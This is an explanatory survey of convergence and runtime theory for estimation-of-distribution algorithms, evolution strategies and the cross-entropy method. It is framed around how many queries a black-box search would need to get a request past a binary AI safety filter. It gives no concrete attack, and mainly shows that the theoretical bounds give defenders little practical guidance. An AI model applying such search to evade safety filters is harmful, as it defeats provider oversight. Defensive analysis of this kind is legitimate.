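# Convergence guarantees for distribution-based black-box search and what they imply for AI safety filters

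## What does a convergence guarantee say about a search that only sees answers?

Black-box search means finding an input with a desired property when the only way to learn about a system is to submit inputs and read the answers. Engineers use it to tune designs for which they have a test but no usable formula. Estimation-of-distribution algorithms (EDAs), the cross-entropy method and evolution strategies all keep a probability distribution over candidate inputs and shift it toward the candidates that score best. Theorists have proved many results on when such distribution-based searches succeed and how long they take.

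Those proofs matter for the security of AI systems because providers place filters around their models. Suppose a classifier checks every request to a chatbot, and users learn only whether a request was "blocked" or "allowed". This is a binary safety filter. Someone trying to get forbidden material past it can see only these answers, not the classifier's code or internal scores. The query budget is the number of inputs that person must submit before one succeeds. It is a practical measure of security because queries take time and money, the provider can cap them, and the provider can record each blocked one as a flagged query. A filter that fails after 50 million queries gives the provider far more time to notice than one that fails after 50, even though both eventually fail.

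Cryptographers similarly study how little information is enough to break a secret code, as Doerr (2018) observes in *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*. Doerr's framework counts only queries, so an algorithm may compute for any length of time between them. For example, nobody knows a fast algorithm for finding the largest fully connected group in a network of n nodes, but about n²/2 queries are enough, because the algorithm can ask whether each pair of nodes is connected and then work out the solution offline. An attack that needs few queries may therefore still need a lot of computation.

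### The sampling loop

All three families repeat four steps. They sample candidates from the current distribution, submit them and collect the answers, rank the candidates by those answers, and update the distribution to favour the better ones. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (Ollivier, 2011) derives members of all three families from a single framework.

EDAs and evolution strategies differ mainly in the distribution they sample from. For strings of zeros and ones, the simplest EDAs store the probability of sampling a one at each position. Evolution strategies work on lists of real numbers and sample from a normal distribution. In the version that Gissler (2026) analyses in *Linear convergence of evolution strategies to local minima*, each round moves the mean toward a weighted average of the best samples, then widens the spread if the averaged move was long and narrows it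 if the move was short.

This example works through two rounds of the loop by hand. The strings have four bits and are scored by their number of ones, and the probability of a one starts at 0.5 in every position. Each round draws four strings, keeps the best two, and moves each probability halfway toward the share of ones at that position in the kept strings. This is the update rule of population-based incremental learning (PBIL), an EDA that Krejca and Witt (2018) describe in *Theory of Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms*, with a learning rate of one half. The basic cross-entropy method for bit strings uses the same formula, but its rate can change over time, as Doerr and Zheng (2019) point out in *Sharp Bounds for Genetic Drift in EDAs*. The samples below are one possible outcome of the random draws.

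| Round | Samples (score) | Kept | New probabilities | Chance of sampling 1111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 6.3% |
| 1 | 1011 (3), 0011 (2), 0100 (1), 1000 (1) | 1011, 0011 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 | 7.0% |
| 2 | 1011 (3), 0111 (3), 1001 (2), 0010 (1) | 1011, 0111 | 0.5, 0.375, 0.875, 0.875 | 14.4% |

Eight queries have more than doubled the chance of hitting the best string. But a one is better than a zero in every position, and in round 1 the probability of a one in the second position fell because both kept strings happened to have a zero there. With a learning rate of 1, that probability would have dropped to 0, and no later sample could have contained a one in that position. The example also depends on the scores differing, because four answers of "blocked" would have left nothing to rank.

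### Three kinds of guarantee

A convergence result describes where an algorithm ends up if it runs forever. Typically, it shows that the search reaches the optimum, or gets arbitrarily close to it, with probability 1.

Runtime results describe T, the number of queries up to and including the first success. Because T varies from run to run, theorists bound either its average, the expected runtime E[T], or the probability that T is at most some number t. Lehre and Oliveto (2017), in *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms*, warn that the average can mislead when runtimes are skewed, which matters a great deal to a defender. Suppose a search gets past a filter on its first query in nine runs out of ten and needs a billion queries in the tenth. Its expected runtime is about 100 million queries, even though the filter usually fails on the first query.

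Many theorems therefore hold "with high probability", which *Faster Optimization Through Genetic Drift* (Florescu, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) defines as a probability that tends to 1 as the problem size n grows. For example, *Runtime Analysis of a Compact Genetic Algorithm on a Truly Multi-valued OneMax* (Krejca and Witt, 2026) bounds the number of queries one EDA makes on one function, for suitable parameter settings, with a failure probability that shrinks at least in proportion to 1/n. Runtime theorems usually cover one algorithm on one function or class of functions, under a list of conditions.

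The third kind of guarantee is a convergence rate. A search over real numbers will almost never land exactly on the optimum, so theorists ask how fast the distance shrinks. Convergence is linear with rate r, in the definition that *Convergence rate of the (1+1)-evolution strategy on locally strongly convex functions* (2022) gives, if the ratio of the next distance to the present one tends to a fixed number r between 0 and 1. At r = 0.9, every 22 steps or so cut the distance by a factor of ten. For random searches the usual statement takes logarithms. If m_t is the mean of the distribution after t rounds and x* the optimum, then

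(1/t) · log |m_t − x*| → −CR, with CR > 0.

Gissler proved this in November 2026 for an evolution strategy that starts close enough to a local minimum with a small enough spread. The result holds with probability as close to 1 as desired. A convergence rate is more informative than convergence alone, but it describes only the eventual slope, not how many rounds pass before the search reaches it. Each round also uses one query per sample.

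Convergence in the limit gives no query budget, because of the kind of condition used to prove it. *Improving exploration strategies in large dimensions and rate of convergence* (Noonan and Zhigljavsky, 2022) restates the standard condition for random searches. At each step, the next sample has some minimum probability of hitting the target region, whatever came before. If these minimum probabilities add up to infinity, the search hits the target with probability 1. The condition makes no assumption about the answers, so a search that ignores them can satisfy it, and so can one whose answers contain errors. *Blind Random Search with Noisy Measurements* (2026) proves almost sure convergence to the global optimum for a search that handles noisy readings by combining averaging with a threshold.

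A convergence guarantee does little to limit how long a search takes in practice, as a small example from Noonan and Zhigljavsky shows. The target is a ball of radius 0.1 inside a three-dimensional cube of side 1. By their formula, uniform random sampling needs about 550 points to hit it with probability 90%. A search that samples uniformly at step j only with probability 1/j, a common recommendation, and otherwise follows some other rule also converges with probability 1. But if the other rule never finds the target, the search needs about 10^238 points for the same chance of hitting it.

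The same gap appears with bit strings. Lehre and Oliveto discuss a simple evolutionary algorithm that stores one string, flips each of its n bits with probability 1/n, and keeps the new string unless it is worse. It can reach any string in a single step, so it finds the optimum of any function in finite time. But on a function designed to lead it away from the optimum, the expected time is of order n^n, or about 10^26 steps for n = 20. Trying all of the roughly one million 20-bit strings in alphabetical order is also guaranteed to find the optimum, and would be far faster.

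### Growth notation and its hidden constants

Runtime theorems describe how the number of queries, T(n), grows with the problem size n, such as the number of bits. T(n) = O(n²) means that T(n) is at most c·n² for some constant c and all large enough n. T(n) = Ω(n²) means that T(n) is at least c·n² for some positive constant c and all large enough n. T(n) = Θ(n²) means that both hold, possibly with different constants.

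An O bound for an algorithm is an upper limit on the number of queries a searcher using it needs. An Ω bound is a lower limit for that algorithm only, and a different algorithm may need fewer queries. To guarantee protection against every searcher, a defender needs a lower bound on the black-box complexity, which Doerr defines as the expected number of queries that the best possible algorithm needs on the worst case in a class of problems.

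None of these symbols gives an exact count. The expression 3n² + 500n is Θ(n²), but at n = 10 it equals 5,300, not 100. The notation can overstate or understate the true count, and the proofs add slack. *From Understanding Genetic Drift to a Smart-Restart Mechanism for Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms* (Zheng and Doerr, 2022) reports runs of an EDA on a noisy test function where the sample sizes suggested by theory were roughly 1,000 times larger than necessary, and the runtimes rose by similar orders of magnitude. Logarithmic factors can also be large. Florescu and colleagues prove a "quasi-linear" runtime, meaning n times a power of log n. The power in their proof is 16, which at n = 1,000 multiplies n by about 27 trillion (with natural logarithms). They say that the bound is not tight and conjecture that the true growth is n log n.

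### Four test functions

Most runtime theorems concern four artificial functions on bit strings, each isolating one kind of difficulty. The table gives each function's value on the string 1101.

| Function | Rule | Value of 1101 | Maximum for four bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OneMax | Number of ones | 3 | 4 |
| LeadingOnes | Number of ones before the first zero | 2 | 4 |
| BinVal | The string read as a binary number | 8 + 4 + 0 + 1 = 13 | 15 |
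| Needle | 1 for a single string (here 1111), 0 for all others | 0 | 1 |

OneMax rewards every correct bit equally, regardless of the others. In LeadingOnes, a correct bit counts only if all the bits before it are correct, so the last 1 in 1101 adds nothing to the score. BinVal gives each bit more weight than all later bits together, so the first bit where two strings differ determines which ranks higher. Needle gives no partial credit, and of the four it most resembles a filter that answers only yes or no.

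The all-ones optimum is a convention, and a searcher who knew it could find the optimum with one query. Doerr therefore works with classes of functions whose optimum is a hidden target string. OneMax then returns the number of positions where the submitted string matches the target. Mastermind with two colours and one kind of peg has the same structure.

### Genetic drift and drift analysis

In the worked example, the probability at the second position moved the wrong way because of genetic drift, which is movement of the probability model that does not come from the scores. Drift alone moves a neutral bit, which has no effect on the score. Doerr and Zheng study such a bit in the compact genetic algorithm, an EDA that samples two strings per round and, wherever they differ, shifts the probability by 1/K toward the better string's bit.

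For a neutral bit that starts at 0.5, the first round is like tossing two coins. If they match, the probability doesn't change. If they differ, it moves up or down by 1/K with equal chance, because the bit doesn't affect which candidate wins the comparison. Later rounds use biased coins, but up and down remain equally likely. The probability therefore stays at 0.5 on average, but in any single run it moves up and down until it reaches 0 or 1 and stays there. With K = 4 this takes nine or ten rounds on average, and half of all runs end at 0.

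Smaller steps slow the random drift, but they also slow learning. Doerr and Zheng show that the expected time for a neutral bit's frequency to reach 0 or 1 is Θ(K²). They also give a bound without hidden constants, which implies that at K = 1,000 the frequency stays between 0.25 and 0.75 for 5,000 rounds with probability at least 99.6%.

Bits that do matter also drift, because their own value seldom decides which string wins. Florescu and colleagues note that on OneMax, a given bit decides the winner in only about one in √n early rounds, up to a constant factor. In any other round where the two samples differ at that bit, its probability is equally likely to go up or down. Many EDAs therefore keep each probability between 1/n and 1 − 1/n, so that no bit becomes permanently fixed at 0 or 1.

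Drift analysis is a proof technique, and despite the name it concerns nearly the opposite: the expected progress per step. Kötzing (2024), in *Theory of Stochastic Drift*, introduces it with a lottery winner who has a million dollars and spends 10,000 a day on average. The money lasts 100 days in expectation, even if spending is random and some days bring in money. The additive drift theorem makes this precise. Let X_t ≥ 0 be the distance to the goal after t steps and T the first time it reaches 0. If the expected decrease in each step before T is at least δ > 0, whatever happened earlier, then

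E[T] ≤ E[X_0] / δ.

If the expected decrease is at most δ, the inequality reverses, given mild conditions on the size of the steps. *A Survey on Recent Progress in the Theory of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2020) notes that when the expected decrease is exactly δ throughout, the two bounds coincide and the estimate is exact. The requirement that X_t never fall below 0 is essential. Kötzing gives the example of a process that starts at 1 and in each step jumps to −n + 1 with probability 1/n and otherwise stays put. Its expected decrease is 1 per step, so applying the theorem without checking this requirement would give an expected time of one step, when the true expected time is n.

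The additive theorem can give a loose bound even when it is applied correctly. Suppose a collector receives one coupon a day, in a random one of n colours, and wants all n. When X_t colours are missing, the chance of getting a new one is X_t/n. This is at least 1/n until the set is complete, so the theorem gives an average of at most n² days. A multiplicative version, for progress proportional to the remaining distance, gives an average of at most n(1 + ln n) days. For 100 colours, the bounds are 10,000 and about 561 days, and the true average is about 519.

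## How many queries do estimation-of-distribution algorithms need when every answer is a score?

When each bit adds equally to the score, simple EDAs can find the best of all 2ⁿ strings of n bits in a number of queries that grows like n log n, which is about 6,900 for n = 1,000. When some bits have no effect until others are right, most of the proved bounds grow like n², which is one million for the same n. On a deceptive function, the running time of one of these algorithms grows faster than any polynomial in n. These results assume that the searcher can tell which of two candidates scored higher, which it cannot do if both answers are "blocked".

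### Three update rules

The EDAs with the most complete theory store one probability per bit, which theorists call its frequency. All frequencies start at 1/2, and the algorithms sample each bit independently of the others. They differ in how they update p_i, the frequency of bit i:

- The univariate marginal distribution algorithm (UMDA) samples λ strings per round, keeps the μ best, and replaces p_i with the share of ones at position i among them.
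- PBIL, the algorithm in the worked example, moves only part of the way. Its rule is p_i ← (1 − ρ)·p_i + ρ·s_i, where s_i is the same share of ones and ρ is the learning rate.
- The compact genetic algorithm (cGA) samples two strings. If x beats y, its rule is p_i ← p_i + (x_i − y_i)/K.

With ρ = 1, PBIL is identical to UMDA.

UMDA and the cGA allow very different step sizes. Witt (2017) points out in *Upper Bounds on the Runtime of the Univariate Marginal Distribution Algorithm* that UMDA can move a frequency from near 1 to near 0 in one round. The cGA moves a frequency by at most 1/K per round, so it needs at least K/2 rounds, or K queries, to raise one from 1/2 to 1.

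Early convergence proofs for UMDA often assumed an infinite population, according to Krejca and Witt's 2018 survey. This assumption removes sampling error, and therefore genetic drift, but it also makes it impossible to bound the number of queries, because a single round would use infinitely many. Runtime analysis has to work with finite populations, and much of its difficulty comes from controlling the resulting drift.

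### The main bounds

Sudholt and Witt (2016) proved upper and lower bounds for the cGA on OneMax in *Update Strength in EDAs and ACO*, and Witt proved upper bounds for UMDA on the same function. Dang, Lehre and Nguyen (2018) analysed UMDA on LeadingOnes and BinVal in *Level-Based Analysis of the Univariate Marginal Distribution Algorithm*. *Runtime Analysis of the Compact Genetic Algorithm on the LeadingOnes Benchmark* (Chwiałkowski, Doerr and Krejca, 2025) is the first dedicated analysis of the cGA on LeadingOnes. Doerr and Krejca (2018) introduced the sig-cGA in *Significance-based Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms*. This variant of the cGA changes a frequency only when there is statistical evidence for the change.

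In the table, c is a large enough constant, which can differ from row to row. Most of the bounds are on the expected number of queries, and most assume that the frequencies stay between the borders 1/n and 1 − 1/n.

| Algorithm | Function | Queries | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cGA | OneMax | O(K√n), so O(n log n) for the smallest K allowed | K ≥ c√n log n, K at most polynomial in n | Sudholt and Witt |
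| cGA | OneMax | Ω(K√n + n log n) | K at most polynomial in n | Sudholt and Witt |
| UMDA | OneMax | O(λn) | μ ≥ c log n, μ grows more slowly than n, λ a fixed multiple of μ | Witt |
| UMDA | OneMax | O(λ√n) | μ ≥ c√n log n, λ a fixed multiple of μ | Witt |
| UMDA | OneMax | Ω(μ√n + n log n) | λ a fixed multiple of μ, at most polynomial in n | Krejca and Witt |
| UMDA | LeadingOnes, BinVal | O(nλ log λ + n²) | μ ≥ c log n, λ at least a large enough multiple of μ | Dang and colleagues |
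| cGA | LeadingOnes | n², up to powers of log n | best choice of K | Chwiałkowski and colleagues |
| cGA | BinVal | Ω(min{n², Kn}) | none | Krejca and Witt |
| cGA | BinVal | O(Kn), with at least constant probability | K = n^(1+ε) for a constant ε > 0, no borders | Krejca and Witt |
| sig-cGA | OneMax, LeadingOnes, BinVal | O(n log n) | significance parameter above 12 | Doerr and Krejca |

With the best settings, both the cGA and UMDA need Θ(n log n) queries on OneMax. UMDA achieves this with μ of order log n and also with μ of order √n log n. Lehre and Nguyen (2018), in *Improved Runtime Bounds for the Univariate Marginal Distribution Algorithm via Anti-Concentration*, independently proved the O(λn) bound for μ between order log n and order √n. Their proof does not need λ to be a fixed multiple of μ.

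The Ω(n log n) lower bound in the table applies only to the cGA and UMDA, and other algorithms need fewer queries. With exact OneMax scores, an algorithm can identify the optimum in n + 1 queries by submitting one string and then flipping its bits one at a time. Doerr and Krejca give the black-box complexity as Θ(n/log n) for OneMax and Θ(n log log n) for LeadingOnes, but describe the algorithms that achieve this as highly artificial.

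### Why the threshold lies near √n log n

The cGA behaves differently on OneMax depending on whether K is above or below a threshold of order √n log n. Sudholt and Witt explain this by following a single bit. Let D be the number of ones in the first sample's other n − 1 positions, minus the same count for the second sample. If |D| ≥ 2, the bit cannot affect which string wins, so its frequency moves as a neutral bit's would, which they call a random-walk step. If D = 0, the string with a one at the bit wins, so the frequency can only rise, which they call a biased step. If D = 1 or D = −1, the two strings can tie, and under Sudholt and Witt's tie-breaking rule one of these values gives a random-walk step and the other a biased step.

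Only biased steps carry information about the bit. With all frequencies at 1/2, their probability is about 1.13/√n, or one round in 28 for n = 1,000. The expected rise per round is

2p(1 − p)/K · P(biased step),

which is of order 1/(K√n) while p is near 1/2. Selection therefore needs on the order of K√n rounds to carry a frequency to the top.

Meanwhile, the random-walk steps typically shift a frequency by about √t/K in one direction or the other over t rounds, and so by about √(√n/K) over K√n rounds. At K = √n this shift is roughly 1, the entire range of a probability, and chance outweighs selection. At K = c√n log n it is only about 1/√(c log n). The probability that a given frequency falls below 1/3 is then at most a power of 1/n, and a large enough c makes it unlikely that any of the n frequencies does so. The √n in the threshold comes from balancing selection against drift, and the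 log n comes from needing the bound to hold for every bit at once.

Above the threshold, the rest of the proof is drift analysis. Let φ be the sum, over all bits, of the distance between the frequency and its upper border. While every frequency is at least 1/3 and φ is large, φ falls in expectation by at least a constant times √φ/K per round. It starts at about n/2. A drift theorem for progress that varies with the distance then bounds the expected number of rounds until φ reaches a constant:

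O(K) · ∫ φ^(−1/2) dφ = O(K√n), integrating from that constant to n.

From then on, each sample is the optimum with at least some fixed probability.

A defender cannot derive a query budget from this proof, because the O in O(K√n) hides the constants. The constant for φ is 10,000, and the proof's lower bound on the chance of then sampling the optimum is about 3^(−15,000), or one in 10^7157. These values simplify the proof and are not estimates of how the algorithm behaves.

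Below the threshold, some frequencies fall to the lower border before the search finds the optimum. Drift takes Θ(K²) rounds on average to reach a border, but a few of the n bits get there far sooner. A frequency at the lower border can rise only after a sample has a one in that position, which happens with probability 1/n per sample. As in the coupon collector's problem, the last few bits take most of the time. With n = 1,000 and 32 bits at the lower border, sampling a one at least once in each of them takes about 2,000 rounds on average. This delay produces the n log n term in the lower bounds.

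Borders matter most in this range. Witt shows that without them, UMDA typically never finds the optimum. With borders, a badly chosen K or μ usually does only moderate harm. According to Florescu and colleagues, the cautious regime, which avoids drift, and the aggressive regime, which accepts it, are equally efficient on OneMax.

Intermediate population sizes can need more queries than smaller or larger ones. Krejca and Witt report a lower bound of Ω(K^(1/3)·n + n log n) for the cGA when K is somewhat below √n. Near the top of that range, the bound is about n^(7/6), ignoring logarithms, which is more than the n log n just above the threshold. They also ran UMDA on OneMax with n = 2,000 and μ = λ/2, averaging 3,000 runs for each λ from 14 to 350. The number of queries was lowest at λ of about 20, rose until about 70, fell until about 280, and then climbed steeply. The frequencies became stable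 between λ = 250 and λ = 300, compared with a √n log n of 340 using natural logarithms.

The survey cites an exponential runtime on OneMax for a version of PBIL that learns only from the best sample of each round, once the learning rate exceeds a constant divided by log n. Steps of that size are too large for the model to improve gradually. Krejca and Witt conjecture that the cGA and UMDA also have exponential runtimes on OneMax when K or λ is below a small multiple of log n.

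### Bits that must wait their turn

For LeadingOnes, Dang and colleagues sort strings into levels by their number of leading ones. If the μ best strings all have at least j leading ones, a new sample has at least j + 1 with probability at least of order 1/n, so the first such string appears within O(n) queries. Selection multiplies the share of these strings by a constant factor per round, so they fill the selected group after about log λ rounds, or λ log λ queries. Summing over n levels gives O(nλ log λ + n²) queries, which is O(n²) when λ is of order log n. The same levels work for BinVal, and *Level-Based Analysis of the Population-Based Incremental Learning Algorithm* (Lehre and Nguyen, 2018) extended both bounds to PBIL.

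The argument allows for drift, since the probability of order 1/n covers the case where the next bit's frequency has already fallen to the lower border. Doerr and Krejca (2020), in *A Simplified Run Time Analysis of the Univariate Marginal Distribution Algorithm*, instead studied populations large enough to prevent drift. UMDA then needs a number of rounds proportional to n/log(λ/μ), and they proved a matching lower bound. Each round uses λ queries, and λ must be at least of order n log n. Zheng and Doerr put the total at O(n² log n) for the smallest population allowed. Preventing drift thus gives a slightly worse bound than allowing it and recovering from it.

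UMDA also fails if it keeps too many of its samples. Lehre and Nguyen (2019) proved in *Runtime Analysis of the Univariate Marginal Distribution Algorithm under Low Selective Pressure* that it then needs e^Ω(μ) queries on LeadingOnes, both on average and with high probability, where μ is the number of samples it keeps. A larger μ makes this worse, although it counteracts drift on OneMax.

In 2018, Krejca and Witt's survey still listed the cGA's runtime on LeadingOnes as unknown. In January 2025, Chwiałkowski and colleagues found the usual quadratic growth, up to powers of log n. That same month, Adak and Witt (2025), in *A Runtime Analysis of the Multi-Valued Compact Genetic Algorithm on Generalized LeadingOnes*, proved a bound for larger alphabets that becomes O(n² log³ n) for bit strings.

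On BinVal, the heaviest bit on which two samples differ decides which one wins, so at the start the tenth-heaviest bit decides only one round in 1,024, and the fortieth practically none. Heavy bits therefore settle before light ones, an effect theorists call domino convergence, and the light bits drift in the meantime. The survey reports a proof that if K grows more slowly than n, many frequencies of the cGA reach the wrong end of their range before the search finds the optimum. With K of order n or more, the expected number of queries is at least of order n².

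The sig-cGA avoids such losses by using more than one round of evidence. For each bit, it records the values that the winning strings had there. It leaves the frequency at 1/2 until the record contains significantly more ones or zeros than chance would produce, and then sets it directly to 1 − 1/n or 1/n. With k winners on record, a bit at 1/2 moves up only if the number of ones exceeds k/2 by at least

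ε · max{√((k/2) · ln n), ln n}.

On LeadingOnes, a bit shows no imbalance between 0s and 1s until the bits before it have frequencies near 1, so its frequency stays at 1/2. After that, it affects a constant share of the rounds, and O(log n) rounds are enough to detect the imbalance. The algorithm sets the n bits in sequence, so the total is O(n log n).

The constant in this result is large because the proof requires ε > 12. With ε = 12 and OneMax with n = 1,000, the winning string initially has a one in a given position with probability of about 0.509. By the formula above, this imbalance becomes significant only after about 8 million rounds, or 17 million queries. For comparison, n² is one million.

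### Functions that mislead the search

TrapLeadingOnes begins like LeadingOnes, but reaching its global optimum requires an almost complete change of the probability model. A search guided by the early scores therefore learns the wrong frequencies. Chen, Tang and colleagues proved in *Rigorous time complexity analysis of univariate marginal distribution algorithm with margins* that UMDA with borders cannot find the optimum in a polynomial number of rounds. According to Krejca and Witt, this holds with high probability, and the proof uses very large populations, with λ at least of order n^(2+ε). Populations of that size suppress genetic drift. UMDA fails here because it accurately follows misleading scores, so a larger sample would not help.

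On other functions, the ranking of algorithms reverses. The survey describes an artificial function called Substring on which UMDA finds the optimum in O(λn) queries with very high probability, while an evolutionary algorithm that keeps one string and flips random bits needs exponential time. Doerr and Krejca also give the example of a cGA variant that pulls frequencies back toward 1/2. It solves LeadingOnes in O(n log n) queries, but its runtime on the supposedly easier OneMax is exponential in its population parameter. A runtime proven for one function is therefore a poor guide to the runtime on another, even for the same algorithm with the same settings.

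Mild deception need not prevent UMDA from optimizing a function efficiently, although researchers first expected that it would. *On the Limitations of the Univariate Marginal Distribution Algorithm to Deception* (2019) introduced the function Deceptive Leading Blocks (DLB) to test this. DLB divides the string into pairs of bits and rewards leading pairs of 11. But 00 scores better than 01 or 10 in the first pair that is not 11, so improving one bit at a time leads away from the optimum. *The Univariate Marginal Distribution Algorithm Copes Well With Deception and Epistasis* (2020) showed that UMDA solves DLB in O(n² log n) queries with suitable parameters. In Zheng and Doerr's restatement, the theorem requires μ to be at least of order n log n and holds with a probability that tends to 1.

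*Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (Wang, Zheng and Doerr, 2021) compares these results with other methods on DLB. Several classic evolutionary algorithms had known bounds of O(n³). Wang, Zheng and Doerr proved bounds of O(n log n) for the sig-cGA and O(n²) for the Metropolis algorithm, which changes a single string step by step and sometimes accepts a worse one. In their experiments, the Metropolis algorithm was clearly the fastest at reasonable problem sizes, despite having a weaker bound than the sig-cGA. They attribute the EDAs' slower results to large hidden constants.

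### Strings over more than two symbols

Text uses far more than two symbols. *Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms for Multi-Valued Decision Variables* (Ben Jedidia, Doerr and Krejca, 2023) extends the simple EDAs to strings over larger alphabets. For an alphabet of r symbols, the model stores r frequencies per position, one for each symbol, all starting at 1/r. The r-valued cGA, or r-cGA, samples two strings and compares them as before. In each position, it adds 1/K to the frequency of the winner's symbol and subtracts 1/K from that of the loser's.

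Most results concern functions with one right symbol per position. The function r-OneMax counts the positions with the right symbol, and r-LeadingOnes counts the right symbols before the first wrong one. For r-LeadingOnes, the 2023 framework paper proved that the r-valued UMDA needs O(n²r log n log² r) queries with high probability, and gave a lower bound of similar order. Adak and Witt's bound for the r-cGA on the same function is O(n²r² log³ n log² r). For r-OneMax, Adak and Witt (2025) proved a bound of O(nr log n log r) in *Improved Runtime Analysis of a Multi-Valued Compact Genetic Algorithm*, which matches the bound for bit strings when r = 2.

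These functions treat all wrong symbols as equally bad, so an analysis only has to follow the frequency of the right one, much as with bits. The main difference is that this frequency starts at 1/r instead of 1/2. In a May 2026 paper, Krejca and Witt therefore studied G-OneMax, which numbers the symbols from 0 to r − 1 and adds up their values. With r = 10, the string 9, 8, 0 scores 17 on G-OneMax but only 1 on r-OneMax, which counts only the 9.

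In March 2025, Adak and Witt proved the first bound for the r-cGA on G-OneMax, O(nr³ log² n log r). Krejca and Witt reduced it to O(nr log³ n log³ r), so the bound on the number of queries now grows roughly in proportion to r instead of r³. They saved one factor of r by measuring drift more precisely. Each symbol starts with a frequency of only 1/r, so it seldom appears in a sample and its frequency seldom changes. They saved the other factor by recognising more rounds as informative. On G-OneMax, a position can determine which sample scores higher even when the rest of the score isn't tied, as long as the gap between its two symbols exceeds the difference in the rest.

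Krejca and Witt's proof divides the search into phases. At each position, a phase moves all probability away from roughly the lowest third of the remaining symbol values. It takes on the order of log r phases to leave only the best symbol. For this to work, the higher groups of symbols must keep roughly the same shares of probability relative to one another while the lowest group disappears. Random updates can upset those shares, and a symbol that gains probability by luck then appears more often and can gain again. A large K averages this out, and the proof requires K to be at least of order r√n log² n log² r.

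The new bound holds only when the alphabet size r is O(n^(1/6−ε)), where n is the string length and ε is any positive constant, so the alphabet must grow more slowly than the sixth root of the string length. Some groups start with a total probability of only about 1/r, and for larger alphabets the proof cannot guarantee that their shares stay stable. Ignoring constants, 10 symbols would require strings of more than a million positions, and 50,000 symbols would require more than 10^28. The theorem does not cover chatbot requests, which may contain only a few hundred symbols, while a language model's vocabulary typically has tens of thousands or more. Krejca and Witt consider the restriction "very likely just an artifact of our analysis", but nobody has yet removed it.

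The older bound still applies to larger alphabets, as long as r is at most polynomial in n. But with n = 200 and r = 50,000, nr³ is 2.5 × 10^16 before including the logarithms and the hidden constant. If the scores are exact and add up over positions, trying every symbol in every position takes n(r − 1) + 1 queries, or about 10 million.

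## What has been proved about the cross-entropy method?

With constant settings, the cross-entropy method can fail to find the optimum however long it runs, so its expected number of queries is infinite. A schedule of shrinking updates removes that risk, but the proof doesn't bound how long the search takes. Theorists have also proved finite bounds on search time that hold with high probability on simple functions. The first of these were much looser than the bounds for UMDA, mainly because the proofs assumed very large samples.

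### From rare events to optimisation

Reuven Rubinstein published the method's precursor in 1997 as a way to estimate the probabilities of rare events in random networks. In *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*, de Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005) give the example of a network of five links whose lengths vary at random. The probability that the shortest route between two points is longer than 2 is about 1.3 in 100,000. Plain simulation needed 100 million samples to estimate this with a relative error of about 3%, because almost no sample shows the event.

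The cross-entropy method instead raises the average link lengths so that long routes become common, then reweights the samples to correct for the change. To find suitable averages, it repeatedly draws 1,000 samples, sets a threshold that only about the longest tenth of routes reach, and refits the averages to that tenth. In the example, the threshold rose over five rounds from 0.575 to 1.032, 1.502, 1.917 and finally 2. Another 100,000 samples then gave an estimate about as accurate as the one from 100 million.

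Rubinstein soon adapted the method to optimisation. The rare event is now a candidate scoring at least γ, and the search raises γ round by round until only the best candidates reach it.

### The update as a best fit

Let S(x) be the score of x and f(x; v) the sampling distribution, with adjustable parameters v that start at u. The ideal distribution for studying the rare event is the original one restricted to samples that score at least γ:

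g*(x) = f(x; u) / ℓ if S(x) ≥ γ, and 0 otherwise,

where ℓ is the probability of the event. A single sample from g* would be enough to compute ℓ exactly, but nobody can write g* down without already knowing ℓ. The method therefore looks for the v that brings f closest to g*. It measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, also called cross-entropy in this literature:

D(g*, f) = E[ln g*(X)] − E[ln f(X; v)], with X drawn from g*.

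Only the second term depends on v, so minimising the divergence means maximising the average of ln f(X; v). With actual samples in place of the average, the task is to maximise

Σ ln f(X_i; v), summed over the samples with S(X_i) ≥ γ.

The solution is the maximum-likelihood fit, the v that makes the selected samples most probable. Rare-event estimation also needs a weight on each term, because the samples no longer come from the original distribution. In optimisation the starting distribution is arbitrary, so de Boer and colleagues drop the weights.

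For bit strings, the fit has a simple formula. Suppose the search selects m strings and k of them have a one at position i. The terms that involve p_i add up to k ln p_i + (m − k) ln(1 − p_i). Setting the derivative to zero gives p_i = k/m, the share of ones, which is UMDA's update. Moving p_i only a fraction ρ of the way from its current value to k/m gives PBIL's update, where ρ is the smoothing parameter of the cross-entropy literature. Krejca and Witt therefore list runtime results for cross-entropy as results about PBIL.

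### What can go wrong with constant smoothing

De Boer and colleagues also ran the method without smoothing on a hidden string of ten bits, with 50 samples per round and the best tenth selected. All ten probabilities were correct after three rounds, or 150 queries. But four of them were already fixed at 0 or 1 after the first round, and the run succeeded only because all four were right.

With ρ below 1, no probability reaches 0 or 1 in a finite number of rounds, but the search can still fail. If no sample in a round has a one at some position, the probability there shrinks by the factor 1 − ρ, which makes a one even less likely in the next round. Take the four-bit example worked through earlier, with four strings per round and ρ = 1/2. The probability that a given position never produces a one, in any round, is

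[(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8)…]⁴ ≈ 0.289⁴ ≈ 0.7%.

The probability that this happens in at least one of the four positions is about 2.8%. With ρ = 0.1, the 0.7% chance for a single position falls to about 6 in 100 billion. The true failure rates are higher, because drift can also carry a probability toward 0 after some ones have appeared. Smaller steps also make the search slower. Even if every selected string has a one at a given position, raising the probability of a one there from 0.5 to 0.999 takes 59 rounds at ρ = 0.1 and about 620 at ρ = 0.01.

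*Convergence properties of the cross-entropy method for discrete optimization* (2007) proved that a popular version of the method converges and finds an optimum with probability arbitrarily close to 1. *Online variants of the cross-entropy method* (2008) restates the theorem for bit strings. For any constant ρ, every probability converges to 0 or 1, and the chance of sampling the optimum at least once approaches 1 as ρ approaches 0. The same paper shows that two online variants, which process samples one at a time, also have these properties.

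In *Asymptotic Properties of a Generalized Cross Entropy Optimization Algorithm*, Wu and Kolonko (2014) extend the analysis to larger alphabets and to problems where some strings are not allowed. They prove that for every constant ρ the chance of ever sampling an optimum is below 1, so the expected number of queries needed to find one is infinite. They also prove that after some finite number of rounds every sample is the same string, which need not be optimal. They think this may explain why earlier cross-entropy runs on a graph-partitioning problem stagnated. A proof that the method converges therefore does not rule out convergence to a poor solution.

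### A schedule that always reaches the optimum

The smoothing parameter can also change over time. If ρ_t is its value in round t and the strings have L positions, then Wu and Kolonko show that the search samples an optimum with probability 1 whenever

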